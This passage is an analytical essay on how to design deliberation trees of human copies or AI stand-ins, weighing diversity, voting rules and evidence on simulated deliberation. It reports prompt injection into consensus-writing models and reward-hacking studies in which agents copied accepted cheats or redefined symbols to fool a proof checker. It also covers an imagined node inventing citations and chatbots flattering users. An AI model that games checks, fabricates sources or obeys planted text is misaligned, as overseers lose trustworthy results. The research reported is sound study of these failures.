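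Hong and Page also proved a theorem that a randomly drawn group can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. They assumed that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve any answer short of the best, and that no solver ever makes an answer worse. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because a group that includes every kind of solver always succeeds, while copies of the best solver sometimes fail. With six kinds of solver, for example, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be copies of the same solver.

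Thompson adds that copies of an algorithm might paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide the work. Romaniega similarly argues that, under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no better than one. This is a good objection to using the theorem as advice on hiring, but it is weaker for deliberation trees, where fifty copies of one person are a real option. Copies of Ana divide the work because each gets a different subquestion, but they all still get stuck at plan B.

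For a mixed tree, the more troubling assumptions are that nobody makes an answer worse and that everyone ranks answers the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't cover dominant participants, such as a surgeon who talks the others into a worse plan. It also doesn't support mixing people on questions of value, such as when Ana and Ben want different things from the trial.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, and the random groups won 97.6 percent of the time. But the values on the circle were random, so the "best" solvers had just been lucky on one circle and did no better than others on the next. When neighboring values were more alike, skill carried over between problems and groups of top performers won by a small margin. Diverse groups won again when the solvers had a wider range of step sizes.

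Thompson had also found that groups with the highest possible diversity, as Hong and Page measured it, did worse than typical random groups, and concluded that randomness explained the result. But Hong and Page's measure treats the steps 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different. Grim and colleagues found that groups chosen to cover as many step sizes as possible beat random groups, so the benefit comes from having more approaches to try. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

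Evidence from real teams is also inconclusive. *Diversity and team performance* (2017), a review on a personal blog, reports no clear overall effect, partly because people in diverse teams may divide into "us" and "them". Hong and Page themselves warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. A designer should therefore choose people for how differently they would approach the question. Differences in age or background are at best a rough guide to how differently people think.

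### Searching and estimating

The simulation models a search problem, in which people look for a good one among many possible answers. Only one person needs to find it if the others can recognize it. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit to combining tools, which can achieve more together than separately.

In a prediction problem, such as estimating the rate of lasting harm, mixing helps because people's errors partly cancel. Slides by Page give a formula for the expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates:

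*B*² + *V*/*n* + (*n* − 1)*C*/*n*.

*B* is the average bias, *V* is the average variance of one person's estimate, and *C* is the average covariance between two people's estimates, which measures how much their errors vary together. If *B* is 1 and *V* is 9, one person has an expected squared error of 10. If nine people's errors are unrelated, *C* is 0 and the expected squared error of their average is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Nine copies of Ana who have read the same things make the same errors, so *C* is 9 and the error is 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, the same as for one person.

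A persuasive participant can undo the whole benefit of mixing. If a radio host shifts all nine different people by two points in the direction they already err, *B* rises from 1 to 3 and the total returns to 3² + 1 = 10, the same as without mixing.

In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf simulated groups of nine answering questions with two possible answers, such as whether a drug works. Each member had five sources of evidence. The most diverse groups were more accurate than groups of the best individuals when sources were right 70 or 75 percent of the time on average, but less accurate when that average was 55 or 60 percent. The best individuals shared so many sources that their group was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. So it helps to add people who have read different things, as long as what they have read is fairly reliable.

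The difference between searching and estimating also affects how a discussion should end. Landemore and Page (2015), in *Deliberation and disagreement*, argue that consensus is a good goal when people are solving a problem. For predictions, they prefer to end with people still disagreeing and then combine their answers.

### What separate trees protect

In a separate tree, nobody else can talk Ana out of her values. This matters even if she and Ben seem to agree. *Convergence and compromise* compares the view that a good life consists of pleasant experience with the view that it consists of getting what one wants. Both views favor good health today, but the lives they recommend may look very different as people become able to pursue either goal much further.

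Ana and Ben might both accept a modest payment to volunteers, Ana because it makes people better off and Ben because adults may take risks if they choose. If they share a tree, an early node may return "payment is acceptable" and nobody will examine their reasons. In separate trees, each can work out what those reasons imply. Ana might then reject a payment so large that volunteers later regret taking it, while Ben might allow it.

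The drawback of a separate tree is that Ana's blind spots repeat throughout it. Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, argue that people reason best when they produce and evaluate arguments in public deliberation. *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* uses the same theory to defend discussion with others. If the theory is right, a billion copies of Ana are a poor substitute for one Ben, because they will readily find reasons for what Ana already believes and have little motive to attack those reasons.

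But Ana may not need to argue with Ben herself. *Why Proposers and Disposers need to be kept distinct* (2021) quotes Mercier and Landemore saying that disagreement helps people consider other opinions "either by witnessing a debate or by being part of one." The article argues for separating the people who make the case from those who decide, which a tree can do with copies of the same people.

### Reading together and deciding apart

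In this intermediate design, people learn from each other's trees but nobody takes part in anyone else's verdict.

1. Each person's tree works on the question alone and records a private first verdict.
2. It sends its facts and its best arguments on both sides to a shared library, without names or verdicts.
3. A clerk merges duplicates, so that each item appears once.
4. Fresh copies of each person read the library and can send written questions to whoever supplied an item.
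5. Each person's tree reaches a second verdict, which stays private until everyone has finished.

People have little reason to withhold dissent when nobody sees anyone else's verdict. In a panel whose members talk to each other, withheld dissent can stop a correct minority from growing. The design also shows who changed their mind after reading the library.

With full-sized trees, this takes at least as much computation as complete separation. A smaller version uses one mixed tree to fill the library, then gives each of the hundred people a seven-level tree to weigh its contents. Each small tree has about 1.1 million nodes, so together they add only a tenth to the mixed tree's computation. They can also record first verdicts before anyone opens the library. But Ana then has far less room to explore her own values, and the mixed tree, like any other, can lose facts on the way up.

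Some undue influence remains in both versions. Whoever words the original question frames it for all hundred people. The clerk decides which items count as duplicates and might merge a subtle objection into a common one. The radio host can still write the most gripping item in the library, and now everyone reads it. If copies at the bottom of Ana's tree adopt his story, it can spread upward through her tree as it would in a mixed tree.

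A designer can limit each person to the same number of items and show the items in a different order to each reader. Separating the host's story from the claim it supports also helps, because Ana's copies can then check the claim before she reads the story. These precautions prevent the host from answering Ana's subquestions or writing her verdict, but they won't stop a bad argument that most people find convincing.

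### What majorities and medians can fix

Suppose three people at a node answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 percent of the time. But suppose one persuasive argument moves all three to the same answer, and that answer is wrong 5 percent of the time. The majority is then wrong 5 percent of the time too. The parent cannot tell from a vote of three to zero which of these happened.

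Even occasional persuasion removes much of the benefit of majority voting. If one argument moves all three people on a tenth of questions, the majority's error rate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.725, or about 1.2 percent. With five people it is about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.12 percent if they were always independent. Adding more voters cannot bring it below 0.5 percent, because that much comes from the questions on which they all move together.

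Large votes depend even more on independence. In another of Landemore's examples, 1,000 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, and a majority of 600 is almost certainly right. A thousand copies of Ana who have read the same things would vote unanimously and still be right only 51 percent of the time.

People who read the same answers from lower nodes are not fully independent. With about 3.3 billion copies, a designer can either put three people at every node and have them share subquestions, or build three separate trees. Three people per node can catch careless mistakes at every level, but all three may believe the same misleading answer from below. Separate trees share only the original question, so they protect better against framing and persuasion.

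For numerical answers, taking the median limits how far one extreme participant can move the result. Suppose five people estimate the number of volunteers in 10,000 who would suffer lasting harm as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.4 and the median is 5. If the last person says 100 instead, the mean jumps to 24 but the median is still 5. The median would stay at 5 if the person who said 6 also switched to 100, but it would jump to 100 if a third person switched.

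The median also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people rate payment at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means allowing it. If the last person claims 1 to pull the result up, the mean rises from 0.54 to 0.60, but the median stays at 0.5.

Neither the median nor the mean helps once discussion has moved everyone's estimate. Suppose the person who says 100 persuades each of the other four to move a tenth of the way toward that figure. The estimates become 13.6, 14.5, 14.5, 15.4 and 100. The median has nearly tripled, from 5 to 14.5, and the mean is 31.6. The median of the private first estimates is still 5, so the parent needs those estimates too.

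### Which layout to use

**A factual question with a checkable answer.** Suppose the city wants to know whether any volunteer in an earlier trial suffered lasting harm. This is a search, so the best choice is one mixed tree of people who would look in different places. They can talk freely, and one documented case settles the question, whoever finds it. A persuasive participant can do little damage as long as somebody checks the record. This protection doesn't extend to the answer "we found no cases", which is harder to check, so a designer should treat that answer as an estimate.

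Some factual questions have no answer that anyone can look up yet, such as the rate of lasting harm in a trial that has not happened. Mixing still helps with these questions, but a persuasive mistake may go unnoticed. Panels should therefore exchange facts, write their estimates privately and return the median. If the decision is important, it is worth building three mixed trees with different people at the top, each writing their own subquestions. The city should receive all three estimates, because a wide gap between them suggests that the answer depends on who framed the question.

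Whether it is acceptable to pay people for taking this risk is a question of value, so each person's tree should return its own verdict. Everyone should get the same facts and the strongest arguments from all sides. The city can then count the verdicts under whatever voting rule its residents accept. If sixty people approve of payment and forty do not, the forty have not made an error that a better tree would correct, and the report to the city should include their reasons.

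Many questions combine these types. The answer to "Is the trial safe enough?" depends on both how likely harm is and how much harm the city should accept. A designer should send the first part to mixed trees and give everyone the resulting estimate before they each decide the second part alone. If the two parts are hard to separate, treating the whole question as one of value is safer. This requires more copies, but it avoids presenting one persuasive person's tolerance for risk as a fact.

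## When the copies are AI models of particular people

All of these layouts call for copies of people, which nobody can make, so any tree built now has to use stand-ins. These are AI models instructed or trained to answer as a particular person would. A stand-in can misrepresent that person, and stand-ins that run on the same model tend to err in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that stand-ins can work. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) trained six language models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policies from the two main presidential programs of 2022. The models then predicted volunteers' choices between policies the volunteers had not yet compared, and were more accurate than a rule that assumed everyone prefers whatever the candidate on their side of politics proposed. That rule is a fairly weak baseline, though, and in a deliberation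 tree a stand-in's answers also have to change when those of the person it represents would.

### Two plans for deliberating by proxy

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described an early plan in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Some countries convene minipublics, which are randomly chosen groups of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and make a recommendation. A minipublic can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot gets millions of questions about values, so Leike proposed a four-step way to approximate the process cheaply.

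1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up the facts, and record everything.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and formative experiences.
4. For each new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions.

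Leike imagined one use in which a ChatGPT user who objects to an answer presses a button, and a simulated minipublic debates whether the answer was appropriate.

The plan limits influence between participants in several ways. An AI writes a neutral briefing, so nobody has to rely on the best-informed participant, and an AI facilitator takes no side. The participants can talk until they reach a compromise, or they can vote. Leike liked quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on issues they care about, each at a higher price than the last. Real voters might trade votes, but a designer can prevent simulated ones from doing so. The designer can also run the deliberation again with different participants to check whether they reach the same result.

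Leike acknowledged that the people who record the original discussions have far more influence than anyone the model later represents, that models reproduce stereotypes, and that simulating someone changing their mind is technically hard. The rerun changes the backgrounds but keeps the same model, so if the model biases every participant in one direction, the result will still look robust.

Habermolt, a public website, applies a version of the idea with real users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. It can join deliberations while the user is away and write an opinion from that memory. Agents can also read everyone's opinions and propose a shared statement. Every agent ranks the statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, picks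 the winner.

The agents never argue with one another, so a forceful agent cannot wear the others down, though a well-written statement can still rank first. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one, so designers can't count on people to notice when their agents misrepresent them.

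The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745 within a deliberation, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began "Technical safety governance is". The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, opinions were no more distinctive when agents had longer memories or when users brought in outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models.

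### Stand-ins for a country

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how well AI stand-ins reproduce public opinion. They had six recent models answer eight policy questions as each of 640 imaginary Koreans, whose profiles were balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each question offered two positions, and two national surveys showed how real Koreans had answered.

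The share of stand-ins choosing a given position differed from the share of real respondents by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The stand-ins were often closer to unanimous. For example, 61 percent of real respondents preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, while 100 percent of the stand-ins run by GPT-6-sol did. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favoring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. Real Koreans over 60 supported strict environmental penalties somewhat more than those in their twenties did, but the stand-ins for Koreans over 60 supported them the least of any age group.

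Leike wanted life stories because people in the same demographic group often disagree. In this experiment, a life story helped no more than four demographic facts did. GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points with no profile, 30 with the four facts and 31 with a full life story. Stand-ins from the same demographic group also differed from each other much less than real people do. On the original questionnaires, two real respondents of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same two options 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two stand-ins.

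These profiles describe invented people, so stand-ins based on real people's past choices, like those in Brazil, may do better. But a tree filled with a hundred profiles may contain far fewer than a hundred people's opinions.

### The discussion that nobody needed to hear

Jang and colleagues then put the stand-ins in groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. After each round, every stand-in privately chose a position again. The discussions looked excellent, because stand-ins replied to each other's points, most gave reasons for both sides, and about half changed position.

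For comparison, the researchers also ran the same stand-ins as monologues, in which each one still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier remarks. For five of the six models, the rooms ended up nearly the same as after a discussion, with an average difference of less than half a stand-in per room. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, for instance, an average of 5.70 of GPT-6-sol's six stand-ins favored the environment after both the discussions and the monologues.

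Hearing others had some effect. For most models, the effect was largest on the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's stand-ins at the start, where an average of 2.50 of six favored strict penalties after discussion and 1.95 after monologues. But on most questions the change would have happened without discussion, even though a reader of the transcript would credit it to the exchange of arguments. Starting positions also mattered little on six of the seven questions, where rooms that began unanimous on either side or evenly split ended close together.

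Earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drift toward the model's own opinion, but stand-ins can also drift toward the model's stereotype of the people it is playing. With no profile, GPT-6-sol almost never chose flood defenses over renewable energy as the priority for climate spending. Given Korean profiles, it chose flood defenses 97 percent of the time, and evenly split rooms of six ended with an average of 5.95 members in favor. Asking the model for its opinion without a profile would not reveal this pull.

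A single line in the instructions can also stop the drift. When the researchers reminded each GPT-6-sol stand-in of its position before it first spoke, the share changing sides fell from 48 percent to zero. Stand-ins run on the other models also changed sides much less often. Judges from other model families rated the discussions with reminders about as highly as the ones in which stand-ins changed their minds. Whoever writes the instructions may therefore decide how open-minded the stand-ins are without the transcript showing it.

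### A nuclear plant in 2017

South Korea held a real deliberation in 2017 about whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Citizens answered a survey, studied the issue, met for three days and answered again. Among those who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after studying and 59.2 percent after the meeting.

Jang and colleagues used each model to build stand-ins for 498 real respondents, based on their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The stand-ins answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, and then discussed the question in groups of six.

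| Support for finishing the reactors | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
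| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The same panel's initial support was 29 percent with one model and 89 percent with another, so the choice of model mattered far more than the stand-ins' discussion. With all six models, most stand-ins favored abandoning the reactors after discussion, whereas the real panel had recommended finishing them. The models had information about the real panel's decision, but giving the plant a fictional name did not make the results noticeably more accurate.

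The stand-ins did better at identifying which demographic or political group was more supportive. Where groups differed by more than five points at the start, the models identified the more supportive one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The test was also hard, because the models had only five facts about each person and three rounds of chat in place of three days with experts and moderators.

The researchers also tested how much an argument's source mattered by showing each stand-in the same argument against its position and varying only the supposed source. GPT-6-sol's stand-ins switched sides 93 percent of the time when the argument appeared to be their own last remark, 75 percent when it had no source, 34 percent when it came from an expert and 18 percent when it came from another participant. Every model gave less weight to a participant's argument than to an anonymous one. On this evidence,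 a persuasive stand-in would have less power over the others than a persuasive person has over a committee, but a good argument from the nurse's stand-in would also be less likely to persuade them. Leaving names off arguments, already a sensible precaution with people, helps here too.

### Groups that agree too much

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used the Wason card task, which has a right answer, unlike the Korean questions. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get it wrong.

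Shao replayed 100 groups' text-chat discussions of the task with one stand-in per member. Each stand-in started from the answer its person had given before the discussion. The stand-ins ran on a DeepSeek model in two settings, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the stand-ins almost always spoke. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 45 groups in which everyone took part. In those groups, all members ended with the same answer 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the stand-ins in the direct setting and 95.6 percent in the reasoning setting. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a second one, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

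Agreement did not reliably mean that the groups had found the solution. On the original cards, the reasoning groups mostly found it. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle" and kept the logic the same. The reasoning groups still agreed 98.7 percent of the time, but the share of all groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 percent to 74 percent.

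Hiding the stand-ins' messages from each other, on the original cards, separated two causes of agreement. In the direct setting, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 percent, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32 to about 5 percent, so those stand-ins had been following one another, as the groups that withheld dissent in other experiments did. In the reasoning setting, 91 percent of groups agreed without seeing any messages, because the same model had solved the same puzzle several times and mostly dropped the answers it was supposed to start from. Only 17 percent of these stand-ins kept their person's answer throughout.

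The error may reverse on questions of value. In a small test based on five student groups who discussed the ethics of AI in hiring, the stand-ins held on to their opinions more firmly than the students had. With only twenty students, this is weak evidence. It fits the Korean finding that a reminder can stop a group's opinions from changing, and it means that a designer can't correct for too much agreement by subtracting a fixed amount.

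### When the model is the dominant participant

The radio host who fills 5 percent of a mixed tree has to persuade readers one level at a time. With AI stand-ins, the same underlying model generates the text at every node, including both Ana's doubts about the vaccine trial and Ben's enthusiasm for it, so its influence on the tree doesn't depend on persuasion.

Suppose sixty of a hundred residents would approve of paying volunteers, and the model changes the answer of one in four of those sixty. The stand-ins then vote 55 to 45 against payment. The city sees a hundred biographies, a lively debate and a close vote. These look like honest disagreement and don't show that one participant has reversed the result.

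For estimates, the damage is easy to calculate. Let a stand-in's error variance be 10, with 4 of that coming from the model and 6 from flaws in the individual portrait. The portraits' errors average out and the model's don't, so the average of *n* stand-ins has an error variance of

4 + 6/*n*.

With a hundred stand-ins, the variance of the average is 4.06. About 2.5 independent people (10/4.06), each as inaccurate as one stand-in, would give the same variance. If a designer divided the hundred among three models with unrelated errors, the variance would be 4/3 + 6/100, or about 1.4, about the same as with seven independent people.

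In practice, models' errors are related. After discussion, all six models' figures on the reactors were too low, averaging 41 percent, 18 points below the real panel's. Using several models is still worthwhile because a wide gap between their figures is a clear warning that some are wrong, though agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

Most of the precautions against dominant people do nothing about a dominant model.

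| Precaution | Against a persuasive person | Against the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers before discussion | Effective, because nobody has heard the person yet | Useless, because the model writes the private answers |
| A separate tree for each person | Effective until the verdicts are combined | Useless if one model runs every tree |
| More participants | Slows the person's spread slightly | Useless once there are a few dozen |
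| Median instead of average | Limits a single extreme answer | Little help, because the middle moves too |
| Several different models | Some help, if they fall for different arguments | Helps as far as their errors differ |
| Real people answering for themselves | Little help, because people can be persuaded | Effective for the questions they answer |

The last row suggests how to divide the work between AI and people. Leike's principle was that AI should do as much of the thinking as possible while people supply the values. In the vaccine example, stand-ins could search the records of earlier trials and collect arguments about payment, then the real Ana would read the results and give her own verdict. Jang and colleagues also think collecting arguments is a more promising use of simulated deliberation than predicting what a public would decide, though they had no data to test whether the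 arguments match the ones real people would raise. When Ana can't answer everything herself, Habermolt's figures support using an interview on the specific question rather than a general profile.

A person can also exploit the model. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, in which someone plants text in their contribution that works as an instruction to the AI reading it. When a model writes the group's consensus, such text can amplify one view or suppress another. If every node in the tree uses the same model, wording that works on one node works on all of them. The defenses Gudiño-Rosero examined include screening contributions for planted instructions and converting each opinion into a fixed format before any model reads it.

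### Cheating that spreads

AI agents readily copy each other's behavior, even though stand-ins may respond fairly little to each other's arguments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this by Sumer Vaid. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, told them not to get around it, and let them report the fault instead. In the team experiments, agents worked through several rounds and saw a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

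According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted in one team experiment also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated even though a reviewing AI rejected nearly every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over successive rounds after Vaid planted one case.

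Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from agents that followed the rules also slowed the spread of cheating.

Something similar happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The system saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs, and the group ended up "solving" all 34 remaining problems. In all, 14 percent of the agents cheated, although they had been told not to.

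None of these agents represented a person, and a deliberation tree rarely has anything as clear-cut as a passed test, but a parent node's acceptance of an answer can play a similar role. Suppose the node estimating lasting harm never opens the trial records and returns "about 1 in 5,000" with an invented citation. If the parent node uses the figure and other nodes can see that it did, they learn that nobody checks citations. The habit of inventing them can then spread, even among nodes that don't believe the figure or care about vaccines.

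An argument from another participant is only a claim, but a submission marked "accepted" is evidence of what the grader will accept, which may explain why the coding agents followed their teammates while the Korean stand-ins largely ignored theirs. A tree can share facts and arguments between nodes without sharing which answers the nodes' parents accepted. It also needs someone to check items before they enter a shared library, since the mathematicians' library spread the false proofs because acceptance was automatic. Each node should also be able to return "this question is broken" as a valid answer, so that an honest stand-in doesn't have to guess.

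## Measuring undue influence and testing a tree for it

A transcript can look fair even when one person or one model decides the result, so a designer has to measure influence rather than rely on reading the transcript. Political scientists have three measures of how a group's views move during discussion. These are easy to compute but don't explain why the views moved. Copies allow another kind of test, in which a designer reruns the same deliberation with one thing changed.

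### Three measures of how a group moves

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues put each person's view on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. *Ā*₁ and *Ā*₂ are a group's average view before and after discussion, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the views are.

- *Homogenization* is the fall in spread: *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂.
- *Polarization* is the movement of the average toward the nearer extreme: *P* = (*Ā*₂ − *Ā*₁) × *S*, where *S* is 1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below.
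- *Domination* is the movement of the average toward the initial view of the advantaged members: *D* = (*Ā*₂ − *Ā*₁) × *R*, where *R* is 1 if the advantaged start above the group's average and −1 if they start below.

Luskin and colleagues count participants as advantaged if they are male, better educated than the median participant, or richer than the median. They compute *D* for each of these groups, and again for people who are all three.

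Suppose five panelists rate payment for the vaccine trial, and only Ana and Ben have degrees.

| Panelist | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| David | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Emma | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.200 | 0.141 |

*H* is 0.200 − 0.141, or 0.059, so the panelists' ratings have grown more alike. The average started above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so *P* is 0.1. Ana and Ben started at 0.8 on average, above the group's 0.6, so *D* is also 0.1. If David and Emma had the degrees instead, the advantaged panelists would have started at 0.4 on average, and *D* would be −0.1 even with the same ratings. *P* and *D* can differ only in sign.

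All three measures are positive here, but Ana may simply have given the others a good reason they hadn't heard.

### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues applied the measures to deliberative polls, a format invented by one of the researchers, James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together. Participants alternate between small moderated discussions and sessions where they question experts, then answer the survey again in private.

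The study covers 21 polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eleven polls took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Topics ranged from the British monarchy to public works in a Chinese township. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Measure | Average | Standard error | Share of pairs above zero |
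|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 0.003 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 0.010 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 0.004 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 0.005 | 44.7% |
| Domination by the richer | 0.000 | 0.005 | 48.5% |
| Domination by those who are all three | −0.015 | 0.007 | 46.6% |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty that starts at 0.6, *P* would be −0.025 if five people lowered their ratings by 0.1 each and nobody else moved. The average group moved less than that. Groups grew slightly more alike and slightly more moderate, and on education they moved slightly away from the advantaged.

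Luskin and colleagues argue that people weighing the merits would produce this pattern. Social pressure should raise all three measures, because people who want approval drift toward the majority and less assertive members give way. Good reasons can move views in either direction. Someone who has heard only one side may arrive with too extreme a view, and a good discussion will moderate it. Someone who has never thought about the issue may arrive near 0.5, and a good discussion may rightly make their view more extreme. If both kinds of correction are about equally common, the averages should be near zero and about half the pairs should be above zero.

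The researchers credit several features of the polls. Participants don't have to reach a collective decision, so nobody has a reason to go along with an emerging majority. Moderators discourage participants from announcing their positions and never ask for a show of hands, though participants can say what they think a policy would lead to. Random sampling and random assignment make each group about as varied as the public, and the briefings and experts supply arguments the group might lack. By contrast, the Colorado groups that polarized were like-minded and had to try for consensus. But all 21 polls share the same basic design, so the study can't show which features mattered.

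A deliberation tree can easily copy the seating and the briefings. The ban on announcing positions is harder to copy, because every answer passed up the tree reveals a position to a reader who hasn't decided yet. A designer can come closer to this ban by having lower nodes report consequences, such as "a payment of $5,000 would mostly attract people who are behind on their rent", and leaving the verdict to the top node.

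### What averages near zero can hide

*P* would average zero if no group moved, and also if half the groups rushed to the nearer extreme while the other half moved just as far the other way. The polls were somewhere in between. The average person changed their rating by 0.203, and the average group's mean moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other. With an average *P* of −0.022, this implies that groups that polarized moved roughly 0.08 toward the nearer extreme, while the others moved roughly 0.10 away from it. (The 0.092 is averaged a little differently from *P*, so these figures are approximate.)

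Averaging across groups in a poll cancels such movements, but a single panel near the top of a tree can decide the verdict, and no other panel cancels its mistake. A designer should therefore check how far each panel moved, especially near the top.

Some of the moderation may also come from inconsistent answers. Suppose a group's true average is 0.5. Careless answers will put the first measurement slightly above or below that, while the second will be 0.5 on average. The formula counts this as moderation, even if nobody changed their mind. Asking people the same questions twice, without deliberation in between, would show how large this effect is.

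A bigger problem for mixed trees is that sex, education and income do not measure persuasiveness. If every group moved 0.1 toward the initial view of its most forceful member, and forceful members were as likely to start on the disadvantaged side of the group as on the advantaged side, *D* would average zero even though one person decided the direction every time. The study is therefore good evidence that organized discussion does not routinely pull people toward the views of educated, wealthy men, but weak evidence about the influence of unusually persuasive people, such as radio hosts.

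A designer can also use the formula with one participant in place of "the advantaged." *R* is then 1 if the radio host starts above his panel's average and −1 if he starts below it. If *D* averages 0.05 over his panels and close to zero for everyone else, the panels are moving toward him. Measuring *P* or *H* instead of *D* would not work. Across the polls, domination was almost unrelated to polarization or homogenization, which had a correlation of only 0.358 with each other.

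### Using the polls as a standard for AI

If deliberative polls mostly change people's minds for good reasons, their results can serve as a standard for judging other kinds of influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used these results to judge the influence of AI chatbots. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of the proposals, talk to one of six AI models, and rate the same proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

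People's average views moved in directions similar to those in the polls. This held for both the political and the chatbot questions, but not for people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issues seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

However, spread (the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 in the chats. The increase in the chats was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. In Luskin's units, *H* was about 0.013 in the polls and −0.01 in the chats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the polls but not in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

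A designer could put the same proposals to a deliberation tree and check whether its participants change their views as people in the polls did. A large difference would be a reason to read the transcripts. A match would be only mildly reassuring, because a tree could move people in the right direction for bad reasons, or move them much too far. The doubts about the polls also apply to this standard, and it covers only Americans and only questions with a recent poll. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the standard.

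### Running the same deliberation again

A designer who has copies of the participants can rerun a deliberation without its most talkative member to find out what the panel would have decided. As long as the copies are AI stand-ins, these tests show how the stand-ins behave and only indirectly how the people would. The tests also need monologues as a control, as in the Korean experiment. It makes sense to rerun the deliberation unchanged first, because verdicts vary by chance.

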